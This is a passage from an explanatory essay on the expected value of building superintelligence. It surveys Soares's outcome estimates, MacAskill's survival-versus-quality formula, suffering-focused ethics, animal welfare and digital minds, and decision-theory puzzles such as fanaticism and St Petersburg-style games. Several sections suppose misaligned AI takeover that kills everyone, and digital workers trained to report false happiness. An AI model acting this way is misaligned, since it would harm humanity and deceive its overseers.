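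*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that extinction risk may be much lower than he supposes. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that nobody should be very confident that humans will or won't survive for a billion years. This uncertainty matters because even a small chance that the risk is low can greatly raise the expected value of the future. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a risk of 20% a century and 10% credence to a risk of 0.01%. Humanity would survive for an average of 4 full centuries at the higher risk and 9,999 at the lower one. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is therefore 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9,999, or 1,003.5, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of the lower risk. Whether small probabilities of enormous value should carry so much weight is controversial.

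### Why Soares wants superintelligence but not yet

Nate Soares expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, but he also thinks never building it would be a terrible mistake. He explained why in a 2022 essay that divides possible futures into seven classes. The table shows the probability he gives each class if humans never build superintelligence, first assuming they meet no aliens and then allowing for aliens. He stated these probabilities as odds and called them rough and unstable.

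| Class | Meaning | Humans without superintelligence, no aliens | Humans without superintelligence, aliens included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Below 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | Below that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
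| Conscious "meh" | Below that, but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% | About 0% |

The last two columns differ because Soares expects humans without superintelligence to eventually lose control of their part of the universe. He gives a 50% chance that an alien species takes over, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. The aliens may be more than 100 million light-years away, so this concerns the very distant future.

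An alien takeover would not necessarily be a disaster. Soares thinks evolved aliens might share some human values, or have different ones that people would still admire. If misaligned alien AI almost always leaves a wasteland without consciousness, his figures imply that a future run by the aliens themselves has roughly a 40% chance of being "pretty good" and about a 5% chance of being worse than an empty universe.

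He expects much less from a misaligned AI built by humans, because he thinks training AI to do tasks that require intelligence is less likely than evolution to produce goals that include anything people value. He calls the default outcome "a wasteland of molecular squiggles", which belongs in the unconscious "meh" class. Aligned superintelligence would do what people ideally want, so it leads to the best class almost by definition.

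Soares guesses that aligned superintelligence is worth many times more than humans without it, humans many times more than aliens, and aliens many times more than misaligned AI. Suppose aligned superintelligence is worth 100, humans without it 1 and misaligned AI 0. Suppose also that the chance of alignment is 5% now and would be 60% after a long delay, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the delay.

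| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never build superintelligence | 1 |
| Build it now | 5 |
| Build it after the delay | 54 |

With these invented numbers, building now is better than never building, even though it leads to ruin 95% of the time. But it is far worse than waiting. Soares sees no plausible way for humanity to avoid superintelligence for ever, so he argues for delay.

Soares's case depends heavily on how much better strong utopia is than weak utopia. Without aliens, he gives humans an 82% chance of reaching either one unaided. If weak utopia were worth 80 instead of something close to 1, the expected value of leaving humans unaided would be at least 0.14 × 95 + 0.68 × 80, or about 68, compared with 54 for building superintelligence after a delay. Someone who would be content with a universe full of happy human civilisations therefore has much less reason than Soares to build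 superintelligence, unless they share his worry about aliens.

### Surviving and flourishing

Soares's essay suggests that the future would be close to ideal if people solved alignment. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people who expect superintelligence commonly hold a broader version of this belief, in which outcomes are all-or-nothing and depend only on alignment. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

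He calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two quantities, S and F. S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or a misaligned AI takeover. F is the average value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill's example, which is close to his own view, has an 80% chance of survival and a quality of 10%. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add (1 − S) × F = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add S × (1 − F) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%. The ratio between the two losses is:

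**[S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F] = 4 × 9 = 36**

If the chance of survival is 80%, raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk entirely, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.1. With 95% survival and 5% quality, raising quality to 100% would do 361 times as much good as eliminating the risk. But a pessimist about alignment who expects success to bring near-utopia might put survival at 5% and quality at 95%, and then eliminating the risk would do 361 times as much good as perfecting quality.

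The formula can also compare futures with and without superintelligence. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of surviving without superintelligence and an 80% chance with it, and that if humanity survives without it, the future is 10% as good as the best feasible one. The average value without superintelligence is then 9.5% of the best feasible future. Superintelligence does good on average if the futures in which humanity survives with it are more than about 11.9% (9.5/80) as good as the best feasible one. If they are 20% as good, the average effect is +6.5 percentage points, but if they are 5% as good, it is −5.5.

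The quality of the future could fall if a small group used superintelligence to take permanent control. To prevent this, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that developers make AI refuse to help with coups and that several companies supply military AI. MacAskill also suggests giving AI good values that it can reflect on, and deciding carefully who controls space and what rights digital beings have.

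### Is 10% too low?

MacAskill thinks the best futures are a narrow target that people will probably miss. He suspects the best feasible future would be far better than a utopia pictured as today's society with plenty for everyone and without its worst faults. People may also be doing something terribly wrong without realising it, and could carry the mistake into the future.

One objection is that many different futures might be nearly as good as the best, so people would not need to aim for a specific one. Another is that people with wealth, time and AI advisers might come to agree about what is good. Even without agreement, they could compromise. Most people's private wants would take up only a tiny part of the universe's resources, so those who care about the best use of distant galaxies might get most of them by giving up little in return. MacAskill considers these possibilities but does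 not expect them to make the average future nearly as good as the best.

A person might also think that value has a limit, so that a comfortable, peaceful and free civilisation achieves 90% of the value of the best feasible future. Survival would then be the larger problem if its probability were 80%, because eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 18% of the best feasible value, while perfecting the surviving futures would add 8%.

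The 10% also depends on how good the best feasible future is. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define that future as one at the 99.99th percentile, so nearly every future falls short of it by definition. If it turned out to be ten times better than they thought, every other future would be rated at a tenth of its previous figure, although none would have become worse. The ratio of 36 to 1 would become 396 to 1. But the average effect of superintelligence would keep the same sign, because the values of the futures with and without it would both be divided by ten.

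MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that people may not know how to improve the distant future. This is a good reason for people to work on survival instead if they have a better idea of how to help with that, but it does not make the quality of the future any higher.

### Worlds worse than nothing

All the calculations in this section have treated extinction, or an empty universe, as the worst case. But a world could contain so much suffering that an empty universe would be better. For example, a cruel ruler might keep people alive to punish them, or a civilisation might create vast numbers of miserable digital workers.

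Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of leading to a future worth +100, a 60% chance of an empty one worth 0, and a 10% chance of one worth −100k. The number k says how bad the worst future is compared with how good the best one is. The average is:

**0.3 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 100k = 30 − 10k**

The average is negative if k is above 3. If the worst future had only a 1% chance, k would have to be above 30 for the average to be negative. Soares gives the very worst class less than a 0.5% chance, and at 0.5%, k would have to be above 60.

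A misaligned AI may not be the most likely cause of such a world. An AI that cared only about molecular squiggles would have no particular reason to create conscious beings. Soares points out that minds with some human-like values are more likely to affect the things people care about, for better or worse. He thinks these shared values make rule by aliens better on average than rule by such an AI, but that both the best and the worst outcomes would probably come from conscious aliens. Partial success at alignment might be dangerous in a similar way, since it could produce a future full of people with miserable lives.

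Suffering-focused ethics gives more weight to preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, than to creating happiness. One reason is that other people's pleasure doesn't compensate a person who is being tortured. Another is that a miserable person has grounds for complaint, but a happy person who never comes into existence does not. On the strictest version, no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, so superintelligence does harm on average if it increases the expected amount of such suffering at all.

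Critics object that this version would recommend painlessly ending all life, because some extreme suffering will always occur as long as people and animals exist. Another objection is that many people who have suffered badly are glad to be alive. Defenders can answer that an attempt to end all life would violate people's rights and probably cause terrible suffering. That is a good reason not to try it, but it doesn't explain why a painless extinction that nobody caused would be bad.

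A more moderate version counts happiness but gives suffering more weight, which MacAskill would set at about 4 to 10 times as much. If the worst future in the example contained as much suffering as the best one contained happiness, k would be between 4 and 10, and the average between −10 and −70. MacAskill is more hopeful because he expects people to create terrible things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones. He also thinks reliable ways of preventing the worst futures are hard to find.

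The future without superintelligence may also be bad. A suffering-focused person might value it at −20 because wars, disease and cruelty would continue for a very long time. If k is 4, the average future with superintelligence is worth −10, so the effect of superintelligence is still +10 for that person.

### Animals

Farms kill tens of billions of animals every year, and many of those animals live in poor conditions. Someone who counts their suffering may consider the present world much worse than someone who counts only people.

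Suppose human lives are worth +10 in total and farmed animals' lives −15. Superintelligence raises the value of human lives to +12 in every case below except extinction. The table shows the effect of launching it, compared with leaving things as they are.

| What happens | Effect on people | Effect on people and farmed animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitutes for meat end animal farming | +2 | +17 |
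| Automated farms double the animals' suffering | +2 | −13 |
| Humans die out, and farming ends with them | −10 | +5 |

Counting animals changes the sign in the last two rows. That doesn't mean human extinction would be the best outcome, because people could end animal farming and keep human lives worth +10 without superintelligence. The figures leave out wild animals, whose lives might be good or bad and might continue whatever happened to people.

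### Digital minds

Nobody knows whether a computer can be conscious, but there could be so many simulated minds that even a small chance they are conscious matters. Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds is about 10^16 times his estimate for biological people. Soares believes that machines can be people and deserve the same respect as anyone else. He also warns that people easily imagine feelings in things that have none, such as stick figures in a comic, so an AI that seems to suffer might not be suffering.

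Suppose superintelligence makes each person better off by 1 and creates 1,000 digital workers per person. If the workers are conscious, each has a slightly bad life, worth −0.02. With a 10% credence that they are conscious, their expected welfare is 0.1 × 1,000 × (−0.02) = −2 per person. The average effect is then 1 − 2 = −1 per person. It would be positive if the credence were below 5%, or if developers gave the workers slightly good lives.

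A society could reduce the harm by giving digital workers the right to refuse work or to change their circumstances. But the owners of these workers might profit from denying that they were conscious. Training could also make the workers claim to be happy whether or not they were, so their statements would be poor evidence of how they felt.

### AI successors

If an AI kills everyone and builds its own civilisation, whatever good that civilisation contains still counts on an impersonal view. Some people might accept it as humanity's successor, as parents accept that their children will have different values and eventually take their place.

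Soares likes the idea of strange digital descendants, but he doubts that a misaligned AI would create any worth having. He is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. That leaves a 10% chance that the share is higher, and in that case it could be anything up to 100%. The chance that a particular one is conscious could therefore be as high as about 11% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1).

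Suppose a good human future is worth 100, and an AI civilisation that replaced it would have value only if the AI were conscious. If the chance of that is 11%, a conscious AI's civilisation would have to be worth more than about 900 for replacement to be better on average. If the chance is 50%, it would have to be worth more than 200. On the total view, a civilisation of digital minds could easily be large enough to be worth that much. But an aligned superintelligence could help people create just as many digital minds without killing anyone, so a human future worth only 100 might be the wrong comparison.

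Soares defends preferring a future with human values against the charge that it is prejudice in favour of our own species. He argues that humans can care about other beings for their own sake, and that this is itself a human value. Caring about everyone does not require people to be indifferent between a galaxy full of friendship and one full of paperclips. His argument works less well against someone who expects the AI to be conscious and kind to other AIs like itself. That person may agree that the AI's civilisation would be valuable but still object to how it began, because adding up well-being ignores whether anyone consented to being replaced.

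## Can value be averaged over possible worlds at all?

Counting future generations and digital minds makes the possible gains and losses enormous and brings in moral theories that measure them differently. Both are problems for averaging, which requires a probability for every world, a common scale of value and a sum that comes to a definite number.

### Worlds do not come with weights

Someone with no evidence might treat every kind of outcome as equally likely. The average then depends on how that person divides outcomes into kinds, even though changing the division adds no evidence about superintelligence. If there are only two kinds, a good outcome worth +10 and a bad one worth −15, each gets a probability of 1/2 and the average is −2.5. Splitting the good outcome into "people flourish on Earth" and "people flourish among the stars", each still worth +10, lowers the probability of a bad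 outcome to 1/3 and raises the average to about +1.7. Splitting the bad outcome instead into extinction, collapse and disempowerment, each still worth −15, raises the probability of a bad outcome to 3/4 and lowers the average to −8.75.

Quantities cause the same trouble. Suppose we know only that the transition to superintelligence will take between 1 and 10 years. If every duration is equally likely, there is an 11% chance that it takes less than two years. But it is just as reasonable to treat every speed as equally likely, from 10% to 100% of the transition per year, and then the chance is 56%. If there are infinitely many worlds, they can't all have equal weight, because the weights must add up to 1. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero.

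The best solution is to give outcomes equal weights only when there is a reason to. The faces of a die are alike in everything that affects how it lands, but kinds of future have no such symmetry. Someone who splits one kind of outcome into several should divide its credence among them, so that if good outcomes had a credence of 1/2 before the split, they still add up to 1/2 afterward. This keeps the average stable, but the original credence has to come from evidence.

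People may not always follow this advice. A respondent who spread 100% evenly over the five outcomes in Müller and Bostrom's survey would give existential catastrophe 20%, and the respondents' mean was 18%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a survey with two bad outcomes out of six might have produced a different figure.

### When the sum has no answer

Even with agreed probabilities, the sum may not exist. The best-known example is the St Petersburg game, which grew out of a problem that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are:

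**1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …**

The expected payoff is infinite, so under the expected-value rule the player should pay any price for one game. Yet the player has a 75% chance of winning no more than $4.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts Cramér's 1728 answer to the paradox, that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If the value of money rises with the square root of the amount, a version of the game with prizes half as large is worth the same as about 2.9 coins for certain. (The encyclopedia gives 2.9 as the expected utility, which is about 1.7. The 2.9 is its square, the amount of money with that utility.) But raising the prizes until they are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of value, rather than money, restores the problem. This is easy on the total view, because each extra happy life adds as much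 value as the one before.

A future with superintelligence could resemble this game if, for every possible future, one twice as good were half as likely. The average value would then be infinite. Since 1% of an infinite value is still infinite, even a launch with a 99% chance of failure would have infinite expected value. If humanity could also reach such futures without superintelligence, the averages with and without it would both be infinite, and the difference between them would be undefined.

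The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that no bank could pay the original game's largest prizes. Similarly, physics may limit how much value the universe can hold. Bostrom's estimate of 10^38 minds at once is finite. Hájek and Smithson answer that any credence above zero in unlimited prizes makes the average infinite. A physical limit therefore keeps the average finite only for someone who is certain of the limit or has a reason to ignore the remaining doubt.

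Mark Colyvan's solution is to compare two options world by world and then average the differences. In his Petrograd game, the player wins one unit more than in the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. Both games have infinite expected value, but the average difference between them is 1. The formula for the average effect of AGI already works this way. If AGI made every possible future one unit better, its average effect would be +1 even if expected value were infinite both with and without AGI.

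The repair is less useful when the worlds don't match so neatly. If one coin decided how good the future would be with AGI and another how good it would be without it, the differences would include ever larger gains and losses, and their average would not exist. So whether the average difference exists can depend on how futures with AGI are paired with futures without it, though the pairing doesn't matter when both averages are finite.

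### Changing the answer by changing the order

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, describe the Pasadena game, in which gains and losses alternate. Someone again flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes an odd number of flips, n, the player wins 2^n / n, and if n is even, the player loses 2^n / n. The expected value is:

**1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …**

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. Repeatedly adding one gain and then two losses gives about 0.35, although every term still appears exactly once. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek imagine someone who writes the prizes on cards, drops them and picks them up in a different order. The sum may now be different, even though the game is the same.

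Two people could therefore agree on the probability and value of every possible future and still disagree about whether AGI does good on average, because one adds the good futures earlier in the sum than the other does. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) argues that decision theory should be sensitive to the order in which outcomes are added. The argument is more persuasive for a coin game, where flips happen one after another, than for possible worlds, which have no natural order.

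In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Kenny Easwaran proposes another repair. If players agree in advance on a large enough number of Pasadena games, their average winnings per game will almost certainly be close to 0.69. He uses this to define a "weak expectation", which gives a value to many, but not all, games that otherwise have none. But humanity can launch its first superintelligence only once, so it is unclear why the results of imaginary repetitions should guide that launch. Hájek and Nover suggest in *Perplexing expectations* that decision theorists could settle the game's value by adding axioms, though people would then need a reason to accept them.

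The Pasadena problem arises only if gains and losses have no limit. If every future has a value between two fixed limits, the sum converges to the same number in any order. Nover and Hájek reject such limits as a general solution, but someone with independent reasons to believe in them can still calculate the average.

### Worlds of infinite size

A single world might also contain infinite value. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, its total well-being is infinite with or without the eight billion people on Earth. A simple comparison of totals would then imply that killing everyone on Earth would do no harm.

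People can avoid this conclusion by comparing two worlds place by place or person by person. If superintelligence kills eight billion people and changes nothing elsewhere, the difference is eight billion lost lives. This method works as long as the worlds differ in only finitely many places.

If superintelligence creates infinitely many good lives worth +1 and infinitely many bad ones worth −1, the total again depends on the order in which we count them. It rises forever if we count two good lives for each bad one, and falls forever if we do the reverse. Counting outwards from Earth might settle the order, but then moving the same people to different planets could turn a good world into a bad one, and few people would accept that someone's distance from Earth matters so much.

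### Tiny chances of enormous value

Finite averages can also produce strange results, because outcomes that will almost certainly never happen can determine whether the average is positive or negative. If a launch has a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of −200, its average is −11. Adding a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future worth 10^14 raises the average to +89. Adding an equally small chance of one worth −10^15 then lowers it to −911.

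Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines the view that leads to such results. On this view, any chance of a finite prize, however small, is better than any certain benefit if the prize is large enough. In his example, a donor can either save one person from malaria or fund research that might one day make infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected-value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

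*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid letting tiny chances of enormous value decide a choice. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering exchanges that multiply the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. Each exchange seems worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

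Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every exchange reckless. Someone who refuses one of them is timid, because no increase in the prize could make up for a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it. The only other option is to claim that each exchange improves on the last but the final ticket is not better than the first. This means denying transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

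Wilkinson distrusts the intuition that we should ignore very unlikely prizes, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a reason to doubt the intuition, but it doesn't show that it is wrong about a chance of one in 10^100.

### The price of a limit on value

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to assume that value has an upper limit, so that no prize is large enough to make up for a very small chance. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, 10 billion years of happy life already come extremely close to the limit. A person expecting that life would then refuse a coin flip that extended it to 10^80 years on a win but added one second of misery on a loss.

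A limit on utility can also make distant events matter to a decision. Let the utility of a universe containing V units of value be V / (V + 1), which approaches 1 as V grows. Suppose humanity can either keep a future worth 1 unit or launch a superintelligence that has a 60% chance of producing a future worth 3 units and a 40% chance of producing one worth 0.

| Value in distant galaxies | Utility of waiting | Expected utility of launching |
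|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 9 | 0.909 | 0.914 |

People should wait if those galaxies are empty but launch if they contain 9 units of value, even though nobody on Earth can affect them. Wilkinson makes the same objection with ancient Egypt, since it seems absurd for happiness there to affect what people do now. A defender could count only the value that people can still change. Beckstead and Thomas still find it strange if benefits that nobody's choice affects, even nearby ones, make such a large difference.

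Some theories avoid fanaticism without giving weight to known events in the distant past, but Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about the distant past still causes trouble for them. If someone is uncertain enough about how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, a risky option can have at least as high a chance as a safe one of reaching any given total value. The person should then choose the risky option. But they also know that, whatever historical research revealed, it would make them prefer the safe one.

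Wilkinson's example relies on a Cauchy distribution of possible values, which has long tails in both directions and no expected value. An opponent of fanaticism can therefore reply that such uncertainty also causes trouble for expected-value theorists, though Wilkinson's argument doesn't depend on expected-value theory.

### Can people ignore very small chances?

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities of one in 10,000 or less. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance of dying within a day, which mortality tables put at about one in 10,000. But small risks add up, so a society that ignored a yearly one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe would probably suffer a catastrophe within 10,000 years.

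The rule's results also depend on how people divide outcomes. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 8 × 10^67, so applying the rule to each order would mean ignoring them all. Similarly, someone could divide a good future into versions so detailed that each fell below the threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a better rule, which almost ignores the best and worst ends of the distribution of outcomes, rather than each unlikely outcome. Dividing a good future into detailed versions then makes no difference. But creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

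Accepting fanaticism also leads to serious problems. A St Petersburg game with unlimited value is better than every prize it could yield, so a player would want to exchange any prize they won for another game. Beckstead and Thomas also show that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. With slightly stronger assumptions, finite benefits stop mattering almost entirely.

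Infinite benefits alone could then decide the question about AGI. Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinitely good future without superintelligence, and a one-in-a-million chance after a successful launch. Launching then gives a better chance of that future if the transition risk is below 99.9%. If the two chances were swapped, launching would be wrong even with no transition risk. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell which case we are in.

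Beckstead and Thomas see some hope because a surviving, flourishing civilisation would probably be best placed to achieve infinite value, if anyone can. People could then choose much the same actions as before, but for strange reasons. Their main reason to prevent extinction would be the remote chance of achieving infinite value, and the billions of deaths would hardly count.

According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks people may have incomplete preferences, which neither require nor forbid gambling on a tiny chance of enormous value. This avoids some extreme verdicts, but it may leave people without an answer when such a chance decides the average.

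Most of the dispute about AGI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. The estimated chance of catastrophe in the surveys is around 5% to 18%, which isn't negligible. Fanaticism matters much more for claims that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than millions of lives today.

### Moral theories without a common unit

People who are unsure which moral theory is right may want to average over theories as well as worlds. This is difficult when the theories use different measures, as in the earlier example of when to launch. The person-affecting view uses the chance that a person alive today sees a safe launch, which was 50% for a launch now, 64% in nine years and 37% in 39 years. The total view uses the chance that humanity reaches a safe launch, which was 50%, 79% and 95% for the same dates.

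Someone with a 50% credence in each view could average the two chances for each date. Nine years would then be best, with 71.5 points compared to 66 for 39 years. But a point on the person-affecting view represents about 80 million people who live to see a safe launch, while a point on the total view represents 1% of the long-term future. If a point on the total view is worth more than about 1.7 points on the person-affecting view, 39 years becomes best.

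One proposal is to use as the unit something that both views value equally, such as saving one existing person's life. The total view also counts future lives, so its stakes may then be trillions of times larger. Even someone with a one-in-a-million credence in the total view would have to follow it almost always.

Another proposal gives each theory equal influence by scoring its worst option as 0 and its best as 1. Launching in 39 years is then best only for someone whose credence in the total view is above about 74%. But the scores depend on which options people include. Adding a plan that nobody would choose, with a zero chance of success on both measures, lowers this threshold to about 71%. Someone with a 72% credence would therefore switch from launching in 9 years to launching in 39.

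Gustafsson and Torpman avoid comparing units. They defend "My Favourite Theory", the view that people should act on the theory they find most credible. A person with a 51% credence in the total view would wait 39 years and ignore the other 49%. How people divide theories also matters. Someone with a 40% credence in the person-affecting view and 20% in each of three versions of the total view would follow the person-affecting view, even though they think some version of the total view is probably right.

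People could instead imagine a parliament in which each theory's delegates bargain, with seats in proportion to the theory's credence. The delegates might agree on nine years, which is the best date on the person-affecting view and a fairly good one on the total view. This compromise needs no common unit, but the result depends on the voting rules and on what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

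Beckstead and Thomas point to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that makes it hard to avoid comparing units. According to the theorem, people who follow expected-utility theory, and who never reject a ranking shared by all the theories they find credible, must act as if they were maximizing a weighted sum of those theories' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. But if utility has no limit in even one of the theories, the sum has no limit either, and fanaticism returns however small the person's credence in that theory.

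In the example, a launch in nine years scores higher than an immediate one on both views, so a person who considers only these two views can reject launching now without a common unit. They need a common unit only to choose between launching in nine years and launching in 39.

### One gamble for everybody

A common defence of expected value is that someone who takes thousands of small, independent bets will almost certainly end up close to the average result. Bradley Monton objects that a person lives only once and can't make enough decisions to be likely to win very unlikely prizes. Wilkinson answers that many people's decisions together determine how well the world goes, so the results can still average out. This answer works well for donations to charity but much less well for a launch of superintelligence, because a single failure could end every other project too.

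Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets people be cautious about the spread of possible results. This caution is separate from utility curvature, which concerns how much extra income or years of life are worth. Her rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability p of doing at least that well, such as r(p) = p².

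Take a launch with an 80% chance of +10 and a 20% chance of −20, compared with a certain baseline of 0. Its expected value is:

**−20 + 0.8 × 30 = +4**

With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is:

**−20 + 0.8² × 30 = −0.8**

A person who cares only about expected value should accept the launch, but someone this cautious should refuse it, because their caution lowers the break-even risk from about 33% to 18%.

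Caution doesn't always count against AGI, because the future without it may also be dangerous. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, humanity would destroy itself without AGI, which has a value of 0, and AGI would raise the value to 10. In the other, humanity would reach 10 without AGI, and AGI would reduce that to 1. Launching therefore gives an even chance of 10 or 1, while not launching gives an even chance of 10 or 0. On Buchak's rule, launching is worth 3.25 and not launching is worth 2.5.

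The result changes if people apply the rule to the effects of AGI, which are +10 in one world and −9 in the other. The risk-weighted effect is −4.25, so they would refuse a launch even though it offers a better spread of futures. People who care about how things turn out should apply the rule to the futures. Applying it to the effects makes sense only if they have a special reason to avoid causing harm that would not otherwise have happened.

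One reply from expected-value theorists is that cautious people may have given catastrophe too mild a value. If it is worth −45 instead of −20, the expected value of the launch is −1, and no special rule is needed to reject it. Buchak would answer that how bad a catastrophe is and how willing people are to risk one are separate matters, so someone could be sure that −20 is right and still refuse the gamble.

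Wilkinson cites another objection, by Ray Briggs, that rules like Buchak's can give one answer when decisions are considered separately and another when they are considered together. With r(p) = p², the launch above is worth −0.8 to one planet. If three isolated planets each take the same gamble, with independent outcomes, the combined risk-weighted value is about +1.5. An adviser using this rule would therefore tell each planet to refuse but would approve a plan for all three to accept.

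A defender can reply that the combined gamble is safer, because the chance that all three planets fail is only 0.8%. Humanity has no other planets to share the risk with, so its own launch is a good case for caution. The objection still applies if people also face separate gambles on biotechnology and nuclear weapons, since the rule may lead to different choices depending on whether they consider the gambles together.

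Buchak's rule also leads to fanaticism unless value has a limit. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-trillion chance gets a weight of one in 10^24, but a large enough prize still outweighs any guaranteed outcome. People also differ in how cautious they are, so someone has to decide whose caution counts when the gamble affects everybody. Expected-value theory avoids that choice by applying the same attitude to risk to everyone, but cautious people have no obvious reason to accept that attitude.

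### If every world were real

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Each branch's weight equals the probability of its result in ordinary quantum mechanics. If a launch's 80% chance of success came entirely from such events, the launch would succeed in branches with 80% of the total weight and fail in the rest.

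If every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, an expected-value theorist's answer stays the same, because the weighted value of all the branches equals the average over possibilities. It could matter to people who follow Buchak's rule, because they object to risking everything on one outcome, and here every outcome happens. They might still object to a fifth of reality ending in catastrophe, but as an unfair distribution, much as people object to inequality, rather than as a dangerous gamble.

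Most uncertainty about AGI is different. Whether current training methods produce safe motives is a fact about those methods, and it is probably the same in nearly all the branches that split off from now on. Someone who is 80% confident that the methods work should expect almost every branch to succeed or almost every branch to fail. The branches would then give little protection against being wrong.

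People could let a quantum measurement decide whether to launch, so that branches with half the total weight launched and the others waited. This might appeal to someone who wanted humanity to survive in at least some branches. But if launching is worth +4 and waiting 0, the expected value is only +2, and if launching is worth −4, people in the branches that launched suffer for a mistake that waiting would have avoided.

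The philosopher David Lewis held that every possible world is as real as our own. On his view, the set of all worlds is fixed whatever anyone decides, so nobody can improve its total value. People deciding whether to launch superintelligence would still have to care about what happens in their own world, without knowing which world that is.

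## What follows if the probabilities themselves are unknown?

Most of the calculations so far used a single probability of catastrophe, either taken from a survey or made up for the example. Experts' estimates range from below 1% to 95%, and there are no earlier launches of superhuman AGI to show who is right. Someone might reasonably decline to choose a number, and then it is unclear whether AGI's average effect can be called positive or negative at all.

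### Known and unknown odds

A person who bets on a fair die knows every outcome and its probability. If the die may be loaded, they still know the outcomes but not the odds, although they could learn them from enough throws. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls the fair die a case of risk and the loaded one a case of ambiguity. It reserves "uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot list what might happen. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie expected-utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to such situations.

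AGI involves both ambiguity and this deeper uncertainty. Researchers may be able to learn how often a training method produces dangerous motives. But over the next million years, a civilisation with superintelligence would probably do things that nobody has thought of.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that people who consider too few possibilities will wrongly dismiss some options as inferior in every case. For example, if developers consider only worlds in which tests reveal every fault, extra safeguards look like a waste of money in all of them. Adding a world in which the tests miss a fault could make the safeguards the best choice.

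People also treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) notes that such choices violate Savage's axioms. Some philosophers conclude that the choices are irrational, and others that the axioms demand too much of people who lack evidence.

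### Lenman's objection

In *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, Lenman (2000) raised a more general doubt about judging actions by their consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection* illustrates it with a doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago. The woman was an ancestor of Hitler, so an obviously good act had disastrous results.

A reply to Lenman, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, sets out his argument in steps. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be, so if consequences decide what is right, we have no idea what we have reason to do. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide us, so a theory based on consequences is inadequate. The reply rejects this conclusion, partly because whether something matters does not depend on whether people can track it. A disaster in the 20th century was still bad, even though the doctor could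 not have foreseen it.

Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness* why an action's effects don't fade with time. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive, and everything that child does then follows from the delay.

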